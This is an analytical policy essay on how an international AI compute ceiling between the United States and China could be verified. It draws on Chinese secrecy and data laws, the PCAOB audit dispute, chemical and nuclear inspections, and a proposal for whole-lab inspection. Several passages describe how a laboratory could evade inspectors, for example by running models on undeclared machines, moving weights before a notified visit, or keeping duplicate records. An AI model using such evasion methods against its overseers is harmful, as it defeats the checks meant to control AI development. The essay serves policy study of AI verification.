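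An employee who handles a document usually proposes its classification, and the head of the organisation or a designated deputy approves it. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows that the procedure strongly favours secrecy. An organisation that thinks a matter belongs at a classification level it cannot assign must protect the information first and then ask its superiors. If people disagree about whether something is secret, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides. Officials circulate the detailed lists of secrets only among people they consider relevant, so an engineer in a private company may never have seen the list that applies.

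A wrong guess about what counts as a state secret can lead to prison. Under China's Criminal Law, illegally giving state secrets to foreigners normally carries a sentence of five to ten years, and serious cases can bring a life sentence. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years for arranging the sale of a database of Chinese oil wells to the US consultancy he worked for. Xue said that the database was commercially available and that officials had classified it only after the sale.

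The 2024 revision also covers data that becomes secret only when someone combines it with other data. Article 64 adds "work secrets", unclassified information that government bodies produce or obtain in their work and that could do harm if it leaked. The law does not clearly define them, as Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* points out.

Geotechnopolit argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that foreigners have exaggerated the danger. It interprets most of the changes as updates to cover digital records, and thinks the rule on work secrets targets government staff. The United States also has a category for sensitive but unclassified information. The revised law requires officials to limit secrecy to what is necessary and reasonable, and encourages them to mark the secret passages in a document, so that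 one secret sentence need not make the whole document secret. This could help with an AI agreement, because an official could release a log with the secret lines removed.

This is a fair account of the risk to most businesses. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* likewise says that the changes mainly affect government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. But a frontier AI laboratory with government customers is much more likely to have that access than a shoe manufacturer.

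Beijing would probably not have to rewrite its secrecy law to carry out an AI treaty. Article 4 requires organisations to publish whatever other laws and regulations oblige them to publish, so the State Council could order laboratories to release their compute figures. For confidential exchanges, Article 37 allows organisations to give secrets to foreigners if they follow "relevant state rules", which the government can write. Article 13 protects secrets that China has promised a foreign government it will keep. That might reassure American laboratories worried about their figures leaking from Beijing, but it would not address concerns about what the Ministry of State Security would do with them.

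### Rules on data and securities

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the "competent authorities". The law defines data as any record of information, which covers routine office records as well as AI training logs. It is vague about who must give approval and which foreign bodies it covers. The US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, presumably counts as a law enforcement body. An international AI inspectorate with no power to punish anyone might not.

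The maximum fine for a company is about $700,000, a tiny sum for one the size of Alibaba, but managers can also be fined. Another part of the law bars companies from sending "important data" to anyone abroad until it passes a security assessment by the CAC. For years companies struggled to work out which data counted as important. In March 2024 the CAC told them that they need not apply for this assessment unless an authority had notified them that their data was important or had published a list that included it. This shows that Chinese regulators can narrow a vague category when it hinders business.

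Article 177 of the Securities Law, in force in its present form since March 2020, bars foreign securities regulators from investigating directly in China. Anyone who wants to send documents about securities business out of China needs the consent of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and other relevant departments. The article also lets the CSRC set up arrangements to cooperate with its foreign counterparts.

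Training records would seldom fall under Article 177. DeepSeek has no listed shares, and Alibaba's training records would matter to a securities regulator only in cases such as the company misleading investors about its AI spending. But Chinese legislators could easily write an AI law that, like Article 177, bars direct foreign inspection while allowing agreed exceptions.

### What a laboratory could hand over

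A training log records which chips ran, for how long, when they crashed and how the model was improving. An inspector could use it to calculate the compute used, but it also reveals information about the laboratory's methods that an official could plausibly call a scientific secret. If the draft export controls of October 2026 take effect, details of a leading model might also need an export licence. Checking a ceiling on compute requires only the chip-hours and their dates, so officials could agree to release just those. But a shortened log is easier to falsify because the inspector has less to compare it with.

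The number of chips in one Hangzhou data centre looks like ordinary commercial information, but the Pentagon could use the total for all Chinese data centres to work out how much compute China could mobilise in a war. The rule on combined data seems to have been written for this kind of case. Chip accounting, which means tracking AI chips from the factory to the data centre so that missing ones are noticed, depends on combining these numbers. Some companies also have a reason unrelated to Chinese law to withhold their inventories, which could expose smuggled chips.

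Some safety test results would be more likely to be classified than others. Beijing would have little reason to hide that a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb, but it might well classify the results of a test in which the model found ways into Chinese power stations. The CAC's comments on a model could also count as work secrets. In that case, a laboratory might share its own results but withhold everything it had discussed with the CAC.

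In all these cases, a careful company lawyer would ask for permission before releasing anything. The long dispute over Chinese audits is the best evidence of how officials respond to these requests when refusing has consequences.

### A decade without audit papers

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record the evidence the auditor gathered and how it reached its conclusions. Foreign auditors of these companies must also accept inspection. The PCAOB works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

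In 2011 Deloitte's Shanghai firm resigned as auditor of Longtop, a Chinese software company listed in New York, after finding signs that the company's cash balances were false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, asked for the working papers. Deloitte refused, saying that handing them over could break Chinese secrecy law. Its partners could have been imprisoned if an official decided that the disclosure endangered China, although it is hard to see how the bank balances of a private software company could do so.

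A 2013 memorandum on enforcement cooperation did not settle the dispute over audit inspections. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that staff had invented some $300 million of sales, and that December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the SEC to ban trading in the affected companies if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found three years in a row that Chinese authorities had obstructed its inspections. The PCAOB made its first finding of obstruction in December 2021, covering 15 audit firms whose 191 listed clients had a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion.

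On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The two sides described it differently, according to the PCAOB's fact sheet *CHINA AGREEMENT* (2022) and Jones Day's *U.S. and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials*, which summarises the Chinese statement.

| | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of targets | The PCAOB alone selects firms, audits and possible violations, without consulting Chinese authorities | The two sides coordinate in advance to plan inspections |
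| Working papers | Inspectors see complete papers and keep what they need | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and pass them to the PCAOB |
| Interviews | Inspectors have direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese regulators take part in the interviews |

Both descriptions can be true. The PCAOB can choose an audit on its own and then tell the CSRC, which has the papers delivered. But an auditor may speak less freely with a Chinese official in the room, and an AI engineer asked about a secret training run would have much more to fear than an auditor.

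### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The day the agreement was signed, the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said the real test would be whether it gave the board complete access in practice (PCAOB, 2022). The board sent 32 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November (Winston & Strawn, *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China Based Companies*). They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong.

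PCAOB (2022) describes how it chose eight audits to inspect at two firms. It began with three audits at one firm and two at the other, then added one at each firm in which that firm had done part of the work for another auditor. It picked the eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. It looked for the kinds of audit that Beijing had blocked before, including those of large state-owned companies.

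The inspectors read thousands of unredacted pages. To test whether they could also keep documents, they asked for one batch halfway through and another at the end, and Chinese officials delivered both on time. The inspectors had much better access than the WHO's team had in Wuhan. PCAOB investigators had given the CSRC a list of witnesses four days before the agreement was signed, and they finished taking testimony on 11 November, as planned.

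On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, which reset the three-year countdown. Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB gains 'complete access' to audit firms in China* quotes SEC chair Gary Gensler's more cautious assessment that the agreement had worked, "at least in 2022". Two weeks later Congress shortened the countdown to two years.

The law firm Vedder Price pointed out that the finding concerned access, not audit quality. Nicodemus, of the trade publication *Compliance Week*, reported that seven of the eight audits had "unacceptable rates" of deficiencies. The PCAOB had said in December that the number and type of problems were in line with those found in first inspections elsewhere, so the results point more to the auditors' lack of prior inspections than to a problem specific to China.

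Inspectors also found misconduct beyond the eight audits. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. In *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*, Williams called the two cases a direct result of what inspectors had learned the year before.

Under China's 2009 confidentiality rules, Chinese regulators had to lead any foreign on-site inspection connected with an overseas listing, or the foreign regulator had to rely on their results. The CSRC proposed dropping this requirement in April 2022, during the talks, and it and three other agencies issued the new rules in February 2023. Foreign regulators can now inspect through agreed channels. Working papers must still stay in China unless officials approve their transfer, and companies still need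 approval before giving an auditor anything that contains a state secret. China opened the papers to foreign inspection without amending the State Secrets Law or Article 177.

### Whether access has lasted

In a September 2025 speech, published as the PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*, acting chair George Botic said the board was in its fourth year of inspecting firms in China and Hong Kong and had reported critical findings at every one. He also described a possible way around these inspections. About 70 companies based in mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year, most with auditors outside China. The PCAOB can inspect those auditors too, and Botic said it would look at them closely.

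American officials have since become more suspicious. Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reported that SEC chair Paul Atkins told a Senate committee in February that new members of the board would examine whether access was really robust. Roland described the review as a response to suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance. It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board since the 2022 agreement, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), and the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards there. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the trip as part of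 an effort to sustain the agreement. American inspectors were therefore still working in China four years after the deal, now on the mainland as well as in Hong Kong, but it is less certain that they were seeing everything they should.

### What secrecy was worth to Beijing

The PCAOB got very little from more than a decade of requests, but Beijing signed an agreement 20 months after Congress set a penalty for refusal. Williams credited the 2020 law, and the timing supports her, though the PCAOB could be expected to praise Congress. Beijing also had its own reasons to settle, since Chinese share prices had fallen sharply and Vice-Premier Liu He had promised in March 2022 to support companies listing abroad. This is consistent with her explanation, because the threat could work only if Beijing wanted to keep the listings.

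The law was also well designed because the PCAOB did not have to prove that any company had falsified its accounts, only that Chinese officials had stopped its inspectors from checking. An AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to show records as a breach in itself. Washington would know about a refusal at once, without having to detect a secret training run. To deter refusals, the penalty would then only have to exceed the value Beijing placed on secrecy.

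Beijing seems to have opened the records it was least concerned about and given up some companies' New York listings to keep more sensitive records secret. Two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two state-owned airlines followed in January 2023. Didi, a private ride-hailing company whose records could show where millions of people, including officials, had travelled, had already left in June 2022 after a CAC investigation into its handling of data. However, the state-owned companies gave other reasons for leaving, such as low trading volumes and the cost of keeping two listings, and the PCAOB got complete papers on at least some large state-owned companies in autumn 2022.

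Even complete audit papers contain only what the auditor had. A company needs approval before it gives its auditor a state secret, so officials can keep the most sensitive documents out of the file before any American asks for it. A laboratory could similarly give inspectors every page of a declared training log while running the forbidden model on machines not listed in the log.

Sampling is another weakness of the comparison. The eight audits inspected covered about 4% of the 191 companies, which was enough to show that Chinese audits had problems because nearly all eight had them. But a forbidden training run might happen once, in one building. If inspectors visited eight of 191 data centres at random, they would have a 4% chance of choosing the one where it happened, far below the 25% that deterred cheating in the earlier example. They could improve their chances by choosing sites with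 the most chips or the most unusual electricity bills, but only among sites they knew about.

Frontier AI records are also probably closer in sensitivity to Didi's records than to a restaurant chain's accounts. Beijing treats frontier AI as a source of military and economic power, and a training log could help a competitor more than an old audit file could. A penalty that secured access to audit papers might therefore fail to secure access to a laboratory's logs.

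Washington has no obvious larger penalty to use. Access to American chips is probably the nearest equivalent to a stock exchange listing. Washington could license chips only for data centres that open their records, and stop sales to a company after a fixed number of refusals. Like the audit law, this would set a known penalty for refusal and leave the choice to Beijing, though the threat would weaken as Chinese chips improved.

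Chinese companies have little reason to give outsiders access if refusing carries no penalty. In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), published on a Chinese state news site, noted that the delegation failed to get meetings with some leading technology companies. The commission had called for tighter export controls the year before, so executives could easily conclude that a meeting would only hurt them.

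Companies that open their records also need to believe they will keep what they were promised in return. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports that, the same month, two Republican lawmakers asked the SEC to act against US-listed companies that the Pentagon considers linked to the Chinese military. The Pentagon had added 65 names to its list in June. The lawmakers may have good security reasons, but those reasons are unrelated to audits, and a company on the Pentagon's list could be removed from the exchange even if its auditor had opened every file. Beijing would expect the same to happen to a laboratory that showed its logs in order to keep buying chips.

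## Foreign inspectors on Chinese sites

Company records only cover machines that the company has declared. An inspector in the Hangzhou data centre could also count the chips, compare their serial numbers with sales records and look for undeclared racks. China accepts on-site inspections more often than its reputation suggests. Chemical weapons inspectors had made more than 700 visits to Chinese sites by 2025. China has been much less cooperative where outsiders might learn something of military value, or where refusing had no consequences. An AI laboratory holds more secrets than most chemical plants, but inspectors would not need to see most of them under a treaty that only limited compute.

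### How much access is safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains the transparency-security trade-off with a model of two states, in which state A fears that state B will arm in secret. In each round, A either offers B a settlement of their disputes or takes costly action, which could be anything from an arms race to an invasion. B decides whether to let A monitor it and whether to invest in a secret weapons programme. The programme costs B *k* per round and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when B lets inspectors in.

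B has no reason to cheat on an agreement if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλD* − *k*.

*S* is what A and B together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and A can offer B some or all of it as a reward for complying. *D* is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and *δ* slightly discounts the future. The left side is the reward that B risks losing, and the right side is what B expects to gain from the programme, minus the cost.

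Suppose *S* is 4, *D* is 12, *k* is 0.5 and the programme has a 25% chance of success in each round. A then needs a 50% chance of detection to deter B, ignoring the discount. If the weapon were worth 16 to B instead of 12, A would need about an 83% chance.

However, inspectors who see more may also learn where B's defences are weak, which makes it more tempting for A to attack or race ahead. B can always expel the inspectors and then start arming. Each side must value the agreement more than its best option for leaving it, and A's option improves as its inspectors see more. Access is therefore safe for B only up to a certain level. If A needs a 50% chance of detection and the highest safe level of access provides only 40%, no inspection schedule will satisfy both sides.

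In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections fail because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. They show that if it could, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. China's doubts about American promises therefore matter as much as American doubts about Chinese promises.

The model's assumption that everyone knows as soon as B's programme succeeds fits AI badly, because a laboratory could finish a forbidden AI system and keep it secret. Inspectors would then have to find finished systems as well as projects under way.

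The trade-off between allowing inspections and protecting secrets is usually worse for closed states. Coe and Vaynman compare a country where the press is free and civilian firms own the relevant sites to one where the government controls the press and the military owns the sites. A visit to the second country may reveal corruption, economic weakness or dissent as well as weapons. China falls between the two. Private companies own most of its leading AI laboratories, but the government conceals much information that would be public in the United States.

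### Why Iraq kept inspectors out

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent a commission called UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq concealed parts of these programmes for years, and inspectors did not learn about much of what remained until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections, and American officials took this as evidence that it was still hiding weapons.

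Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors mainly to protect himself. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam slept in palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that hid the weapons programmes was also responsible for his bodyguards. Nearly all the obstructed visits were to sites of this kind. Captured tapes record Saddam and senior officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

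Iraq had cheated before, so the United States had good reason to be suspicious. But it drew the wrong conclusion when Iraq refused inspectors access, and partly for that reason invaded in 2003. If China closed a building to AI inspectors, this would be weak evidence of a forbidden training run inside, unless the building contained nothing else that Beijing wanted to hide.

American and Soviet negotiators worked around this problem in the 1980s. In talks on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had concluded that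 its generals objected to inspections mostly because they would expose waste and incompetence. Some violations could still have escaped detection, but both governments considered the monitoring good enough.

### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Nearly every technology with military uses also has civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features determine how hard such a technology is to control. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which affects how much monitoring they need. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are more likely to come across unrelated secrets.

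The two researchers examined 24 technologies over 29 periods. The results include:

| Technology | Military and civilian uses | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Easy to tell apart | Low | Limits, with a mix of checks |
| Warships and other vessels | Easy to tell apart | High | Limits, checked by each side's own intelligence |
| Nuclear technology | Hard to tell apart | Low | Intrusive inspections |
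| Chemicals | Hard to tell apart | Low in armed forces, high in industry | Intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Hard to tell apart | Low in armed forces, high in industry | A ban without verification |
| Cyber weapons | Hard to tell apart | High | No agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology is highly integrated and its uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors would need to see the inner workings of an AI system to know what it was for, and governments would refuse because so much else depends on the same technology. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they build, but admit that this allows a response only after the damage is done.

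This is a reasonable forecast for a ban on military AI, but a compute ceiling would apply to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors would not have to establish a model's purpose. They would still have to distinguish training from serving customers on the same chips, which is hard to measure but probably easier than inferring intentions from code. A ceiling would therefore make AI somewhat more like warships, where integration is high but violations are easier to recognise. States have often reached agreements on warships by restricting inspections or doing without them.

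The forecast is also less certain than the table suggests. Chemicals and biotechnology have the same scores, but only chemicals are subject to intrusive inspections, so something besides these two features must matter. The data also exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, as much military AI does.

A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to distinguish over time. American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964, when space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos and were much easier to tell apart from space rockets. Governments could try to create a similar distinction in AI by requiring some data centres to use equipment that can run models but not train large ones.

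### Seven hundred chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit civilian factories that could help make them. China has received more of these inspections than any other member. China Daily reports a total of 701 by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports 710 by March 2025.

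Many of the other visits concern chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China in 1945. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) counts 146 of these inspections by April 2023. Beijing has good reason to welcome them, because they document Japan's failure to clear the weapons on time. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026) describes a visit to the disposal sites by the head of the OPCW and diplomats from 12 countries. But China has also admitted inspectors where it had more to lose, as in 2019, when OPCW staff made a technical visit to a small facility at a military institute for chemical defence.

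The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* balances the interests of inspectors and hosts. A government can reject any inspector in advance, but it can't remove one from a team after it has received notice of a visit. Inspectors have diplomatic immunity and may send coded messages to their headquarters. The host must get them to the site within 12 hours of their arrival in the country. The inspectors choose what to examine, but host officials may accompany them and sit in on interviews.

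Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host country gets 48 hours' notice of an inspection at a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some civilian uses but could help make weapons. Each inspection can last up to 96 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it, and each site can be inspected at most twice a year. Inspectors check production records and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. If they ask to see other parts of the site, the host can restrict their access to protect unrelated secrets. Ordinary chemical plants get 120 hours' notice and a visit of 24 hours, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections* (2021), which sets out the rules for American companies.

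The party-state's reach into companies seems to help these visits run smoothly. Seventeen government departments coordinate China's part, and regions with large chemical industries have offices down to county level. A factory manager cannot easily turn inspectors away after Beijing has agreed to admit them. China says every inspection has confirmed its compliance, but the OPCW keeps individual reports confidential, so outsiders cannot check this.

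The inspections cover only a small share of the industry. In 2023 China declared 1,390 plant sites large enough to inspect, about 28% of the world total. Chinese figures imply 33 industrial inspections between April 2023 and the end of 2024, or roughly 20 a year. At that rate, a site chosen at random would have about a 1.4% chance of a visit each year. The OPCW visits riskier plants more often, but its resources are limited. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), the UK government supports restoring industry inspections to 241 a year worldwide. China wants inspectors to spread their visits more evenly between countries and not to increase the burden on companies. It has some influence over their work because it pays more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, according to *Statement by Ambassador Tan Jian, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (Tan, 2025).

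Routine inspections go only to declared sites. The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site anywhere in another member's territory, but no government used this right in the convention's first 25 years. Routine inspections have not ended American suspicions. The Washington Times (2025) reported the State Department's concerns about Chinese work on toxins and agents derived from pharmaceuticals. The department also said that nobody had ever verified the dismantling of China's former biological weapons programme. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors who could verify it.

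### Nuclear sites and export checks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities in China under an agreement that took effect in 1989. China gives the agency a list of facilities, the agency picks a few to inspect, and China can take a facility off the list. The sites China has offered include a uranium enrichment plant built with Russian centrifuges. An additional protocol, in force since 2002, mainly requires China to report its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

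China has been less consistent about reporting its plutonium, which can fuel reactors or bombs. In 1997 it joined eight other countries in promising to publish their civilian stocks each year. In its last declaration, it reported 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016. It then stopped reporting while building plants to extract more plutonium and reactors that could produce material suitable for weapons. The arrangement was voluntary and had no penalty for leaving. The declarations ended just as they would have become more informative, though this does not prove that China has diverted civilian plutonium.

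American end-use checks come closer to what an AI treaty would need. When an American company sells controlled technology to a Chinese buyer, the US Commerce Department may send an officer to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. Under an understanding from 2004, China's commerce ministry arranges these visits and its officials attend them. The ministry can therefore stop a check by never setting a date, without having to refuse it.

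By early 2022 the US Commerce Department had been waiting about two years to carry out many of its checks in China. In February it put 33 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. Two of them were units of WuXi Biologics, a drug manufacturer that seems to have wanted a visit as much as the Americans did. In October the department set deadlines. If a foreign government held up a check for 60 days, the company would go on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it could go on the much more damaging Entity List. China began scheduling visits. In December the department took 25 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List after successful checks. It moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because Moscow had continued to block checks on them.

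Beijing's behaviour in these cases depended partly on what it stood to lose by refusing. Members of the chemical convention may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out would have hurt a huge Chinese industry. Access for both the end-use checks and the American audit inspections improved after Washington set penalties for delay. China could stop its plutonium declarations without penalty.

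The sensitivity of the information mattered too. Chemical inspectors learn little about the rest of China's armed forces, the IAEA sees only the nuclear plants that Beijing offers, and an end-use officer looks at a few machines in one building. The chemical weapons rules also bind every member state, and inspectors visit American factories under them. End-use checks, by contrast, serve export controls that China regards as an attempt to hold it back.

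An AI data centre is a civilian site, like a chemical plant, and a treaty could apply the same rules to both countries. But Beijing would worry much more about foreign inspectors counting all its compute than about them counting its solvents, and would probably refuse inspections unless the penalty for refusing was substantial.

### Watching the inspector

Foreign visitors to China give fingerprints at the border and must register their accommodation with the police. Officials could use cameras and real-name phone accounts to follow an AI inspector almost everywhere. They could also watch the inspector's hotel room and try to get into the inspector's laptop. This surveillance may not matter much during a visit to a declared site, because the host already knows where the inspector is going. It matters more if inspectors want to arrive without warning, compare notes in private or meet someone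 from the laboratory.

Advance notice of an inspection helps a cheating AI laboratory more than a cheating chemical plant. Traces of forbidden chemicals can remain in pipes and drains even after two days of cleaning. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes in a common format. A company could copy it to another site in under half an hour over a 10-gigabit connection, then delete the original. The chips would be much harder to move. An AI inspectorate should therefore rely on hardware, sealed meters and records stored outside the laboratory's control, rather than expect to find the forbidden model on a disk.

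Surveillance would damage interviews most, because frightened engineers would probably repeat what the company had rehearsed with them. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq, reported that his team had requested private interviews with about 11 Iraqis in Baghdad, all of whom wanted an Iraqi official present. Iraq had no weapons stockpiles left for them to reveal, but many outsiders assumed they were hiding something.

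Because engineers are afraid to talk even at honest laboratories, their silence is almost useless as evidence of cheating. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a laboratory is cheating. Suppose also that engineers would refuse to speak privately 90% of the time at a cheating laboratory and 80% of the time at an honest one. A refusal would then raise the chance of cheating only to about 11%. An engineer who spoke freely would tell inspectors more, but might be severely punished for it.

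China's Counter-Espionage Law adds to that fear. A revision in force since July 2023 extended the definition of espionage from state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests". The law also lets investigators search devices and stop suspects from leaving the country. It does not define the boundary between ordinary research and work on national security.

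Commercial research in China had already proved risky for the people doing it. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for prospective business partners, and detained five Chinese employees. They later fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without approval, and did not release the last of the five until March 2025. Police also questioned staff at the consultancy Bain in Shanghai and raided Capvision, which puts clients in touch with industry experts. In March 2023 the authorities also detained an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas as he was about to fly home, and in 2025 he was sentenced to three and a half years for espionage. Little of the evidence against him is public, so it is hard to judge whether he was a spy.

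These cases began before the revised law took effect, so its new wording did not create the danger. They also show that local people face most of it. Treaty inspectors would have immunity, as chemical weapons inspectors do, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not extend it to the people they question or to locally hired interpreters and analysts, whom an AI inspectorate would need in large numbers. An AI treaty would have to protect both groups in Chinese law, with wording specific enough for an engineer to know which questions it was legal to answer. Even then, many would doubt that the MSS would respect those protections.

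### Inspectors as spies

Chinese officials have reason to fear that inspectors would spy. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the work of UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission in Iraq, to eavesdrop on the units that protected Saddam Hussein. Many UNSCOM staff had been on loan from governments, so the UN replaced the commission that year with one whose inspectors were UN employees.

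The more recent example of Iran is at least as discouraging. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, including some that IAEA inspectors had visited for years. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping the attackers and suspended cooperation with it. No public evidence shows that inspectors supplied the targets, and satellites had photographed the main sites long before. But a Chinese general could reasonably conclude that opening a site to inspectors does not protect it and may make it easier to hit. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran covered civilian nuclear plants thoroughly but left out military bases, partly because access to them might have revealed targets.

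In theory, a neutral inspectorate would help by reporting only whether a country was complying and keeping everything else confidential. Both governments would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other side's spies had not penetrated it. After Iraq, Beijing would especially doubt that American spies had been kept out, and Washington would worry that Chinese staff were spying.

The United States also protects its secrets from inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* describes how the bureau, part of the Commerce Department, hosts and escorts OPCW teams at American plants. The bureau also advises companies to identify confidential business information and anything bearing on national security before inspectors arrive. Congress went further in 1998, when it allowed the president to refuse a chemical inspection on national security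 grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Americans would call these exceptions loopholes if China copied them into an AI treaty.

### Opening whole laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes much deeper access. It credits the underlying idea to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Under "whole-lab inspection", the United States and China would station inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could question staff and read, but not alter, internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. AI agents would search this material for suspicious activity.

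With this much access, inspectors could check compliance with rules far more detailed than a compute ceiling. They could look at a company's largest computing jobs to see whether AI was designing its own successor, limit how long agents worked without supervision, and measure how much a model's abilities improved after its main training run. The commentary argues that none of this requires new technology, while devices that verify compliance without revealing secrets may take years to become reliable against a determined government.

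Under the proposal, each country would learn the other's trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that this is tolerable because the secrets already leak. Employees move between companies, researchers publish their work, and governments can bribe insiders, coerce them or break into networks. If one country raced ahead, its rival would soon steal enough to catch up. Both would also suffer from mass unemployment, terrorism or uncontrolled agents, whichever country's AI caused them.

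Some of these assumptions hold in both countries. Engineers need extensive logs to find out why large training runs fail, and inspectors could use those logs. Close monitoring of employees may even make a Chinese laboratory easier to inspect than an American one, provided the company does not keep a second set of records. A wider range of inspections would also be workable if both governments came to see an AI race as a disaster. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the benefit of avoiding a race would then grow, so each government would need less monitoring to deter the other and could tolerate more exposure.

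The argument about leaks is weaker. If theft already kept the two countries level, the United States would have no lead to protect. Stealing part of a method is slower and riskier than reading a company's messages daily as an inspector, and the United States, as the leader, would give away more than it received. A Chinese programme that then broke the agreement could catch up faster, so whole-lab inspection would itself create some of the need for more intensive monitoring in Gan's model.

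In China, the most serious problem is that the files inspectors need may also hold other secrets. Alibaba and Tencent develop frontier models and also run services that hundreds of millions of Chinese people use to talk and pay. Their internal messages may include orders from censors, police requests for data and discussions in Party committees. An inspector searching for a forbidden training run could learn how the party-state watches its citizens. Beijing would probably fear this more than losing an algorithm, for the same reason that Saddam Hussein protected the office that supplied his bodyguards. A specialist company such as DeepSeek would be easier to inspect, though it also deals with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

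American companies hold comparable material, such as private customer data, legal advice and work for the Pentagon. China might put an agreement into effect faster than the United States, because a Chinese company could not realistically resist an order from Beijing to admit inspectors. An American company could ask a court to block a foreign government's access to its messages, and Congress would face heavy lobbying to protect it.

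Whole-lab inspection also covers only known laboratories. The commentary proposes finding hidden ones by using the main suppliers' records to account for chips, supported by satellite images and electricity data. Washington could order Nvidia to hand over its records. China would have to disclose the records of its own chipmakers, whose output figures it also guards, and somebody would have to account for smuggled chips.

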